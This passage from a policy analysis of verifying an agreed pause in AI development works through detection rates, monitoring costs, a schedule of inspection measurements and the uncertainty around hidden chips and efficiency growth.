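A delay is more useful if officials can discover the violation before the delay ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and respond before the cheat catches up. It has 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep adding compute, a cheat who begins a year later needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one who begins after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a violation is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

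In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors would need to uncover violations at a rate of about 0.032 a month, which means they would take 31 months on average to find a continuing violation. But deterrence is a low standard, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of escaping detection. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. The result also depends on how much each country values being ahead, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence on which to base those values.

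Longer delays are also useful in the invented case because they give inspectors more time to discover the run. At the same detection rate, inspectors would have about a 44 percent chance of discovering a 560-day run. If better checks stretched the run to 1,250 days, the chance would rise to 73 percent. If efficiency gains shortened it to 330 days, the chance would fall to 29 percent.

But longer delays have to remain affordable. Suppose the checks use 2 percent of the declared chips' time. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the lost computing time costs $1.3 million a day, or about $0.7 billion over 560 days. Switching off all the declared chips would leave the developer 20,000 usable ones and stretch the run to about 1,800 days, but would cost $64 million a day, or about $116 billion in total, which is more than 160 times the cost for three times the delay. Better checks that reached the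 1 percent target and used 10 percent of the chips' time would cost about $8 billion over 1,250 days.

These sums leave out inspectors' wages and the losses of customers who cannot find another service, but they are useful for comparing policies, and they suggest that a general shutdown should be brief. Cost can also end a limit early. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed for deterrence becomes too expensive for the countries to continue after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months.

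### What to measure, and when

Officials cannot measure most of the inputs on the first morning, but they can replace the guesses one by one.

| When | What to measure | Reading that suggests the limit is holding | Reading that suggests it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Declared chips as a share of those in sellers' records | Above 90 percent, with the rest spread among small holders | Several large buyers missing |
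| One week | Electricity use at sites that were training models | A fall, or a documented switch to serving customers | No change and no explanation |
| Three months | Share of declared computing that inspectors can explain | 99 percent or more | 95 percent or less, with no improvement |
| Three months | Exempt chips and foreign rentals | Steady, or rising with the users' known business | Rising quickly just after the limit began |
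| Three months | Resale price of smuggled chips | Rising while dealers have less to sell | Falling while dealers have more to sell |
| One year | Share of chips found by chance that were already in the register | Nearly all | Many missing |
| One year | Ability of new models compared with their declared compute | In line with known methods | Much better than known methods can explain |
| One year | Cost to permitted users | Steady or falling | Rising, with more requests for exemptions |

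A low declaration rate in the first week is weak evidence of cheating. The company may be slow to count its chips, and sellers' records may still list machines the company has resold. Officials should use the missing entries to decide whom to visit first. A high declaration rate is only mildly reassuring, because 10,000 hidden chips would be 1 percent of the hypothetical developer's stock.

By the third month, the most important measure is the share of declared work that inspectors can explain, which they should not estimate from the operators' records alone. The government could ask a few cooperative sites to run training jobs without telling the inspectors, then count how many the inspectors find. If they miss 10 of 100, officials should not claim to be catching 99 percent of violations. Officials should be equally cautious about the price of smuggled chips, which also falls when a better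 chip comes out.

After a year, officials can test the register against chips that turned up in other ways, such as through bankruptcies, fires and tips. If 1,900 of 2,000 such chips were already registered, the register probably covers at most 95 percent of the stock, because carefully hidden chips are unlikely to turn up by chance. For a stock of a million, that would mean at least 50,000 unregistered chips, five times the number in the example.

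An annual review may also come too late, because the invented developer could finish in 330 days with 3-fold efficiency gains. Officials should therefore repeat the calculation every month and hold the full review no later than halfway to the earliest finishing date.

### Inputs that nobody can estimate well

The number of hidden chips is the most obvious gap. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, intelligence agencies' past counts of rivals' hidden weapons had a median error of 15 percent, and chips will probably be easier to count. A 15 percent error on a million chips would be 150,000 chips. If all of those were hidden and usable, the forbidden run would take about 180 days.

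Estimates of efficiency growth are no more precise. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year, the top of the estimated range, the original run would also take about 180 days. The scattering factor of 0.4 is close to Rahman's estimate that dividing a run among small sites triples its cost, but he simulated a much smaller run. Nobody has publicly shown that inspectors can account for 95 percent of the work in a large data centre, let alone 99 percent.

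These uncertainties multiply. With 5,000 hidden chips, 1 percent of declared work unaccounted for and a scattering factor of 0.2, the run would take more than eight years. With 50,000 hidden chips, 10 percent unaccounted for and a factor of 0.8, it would take four months. Until officials have tested their inspectors and their register, any estimate of the delay they publish should be a range at least this wide.
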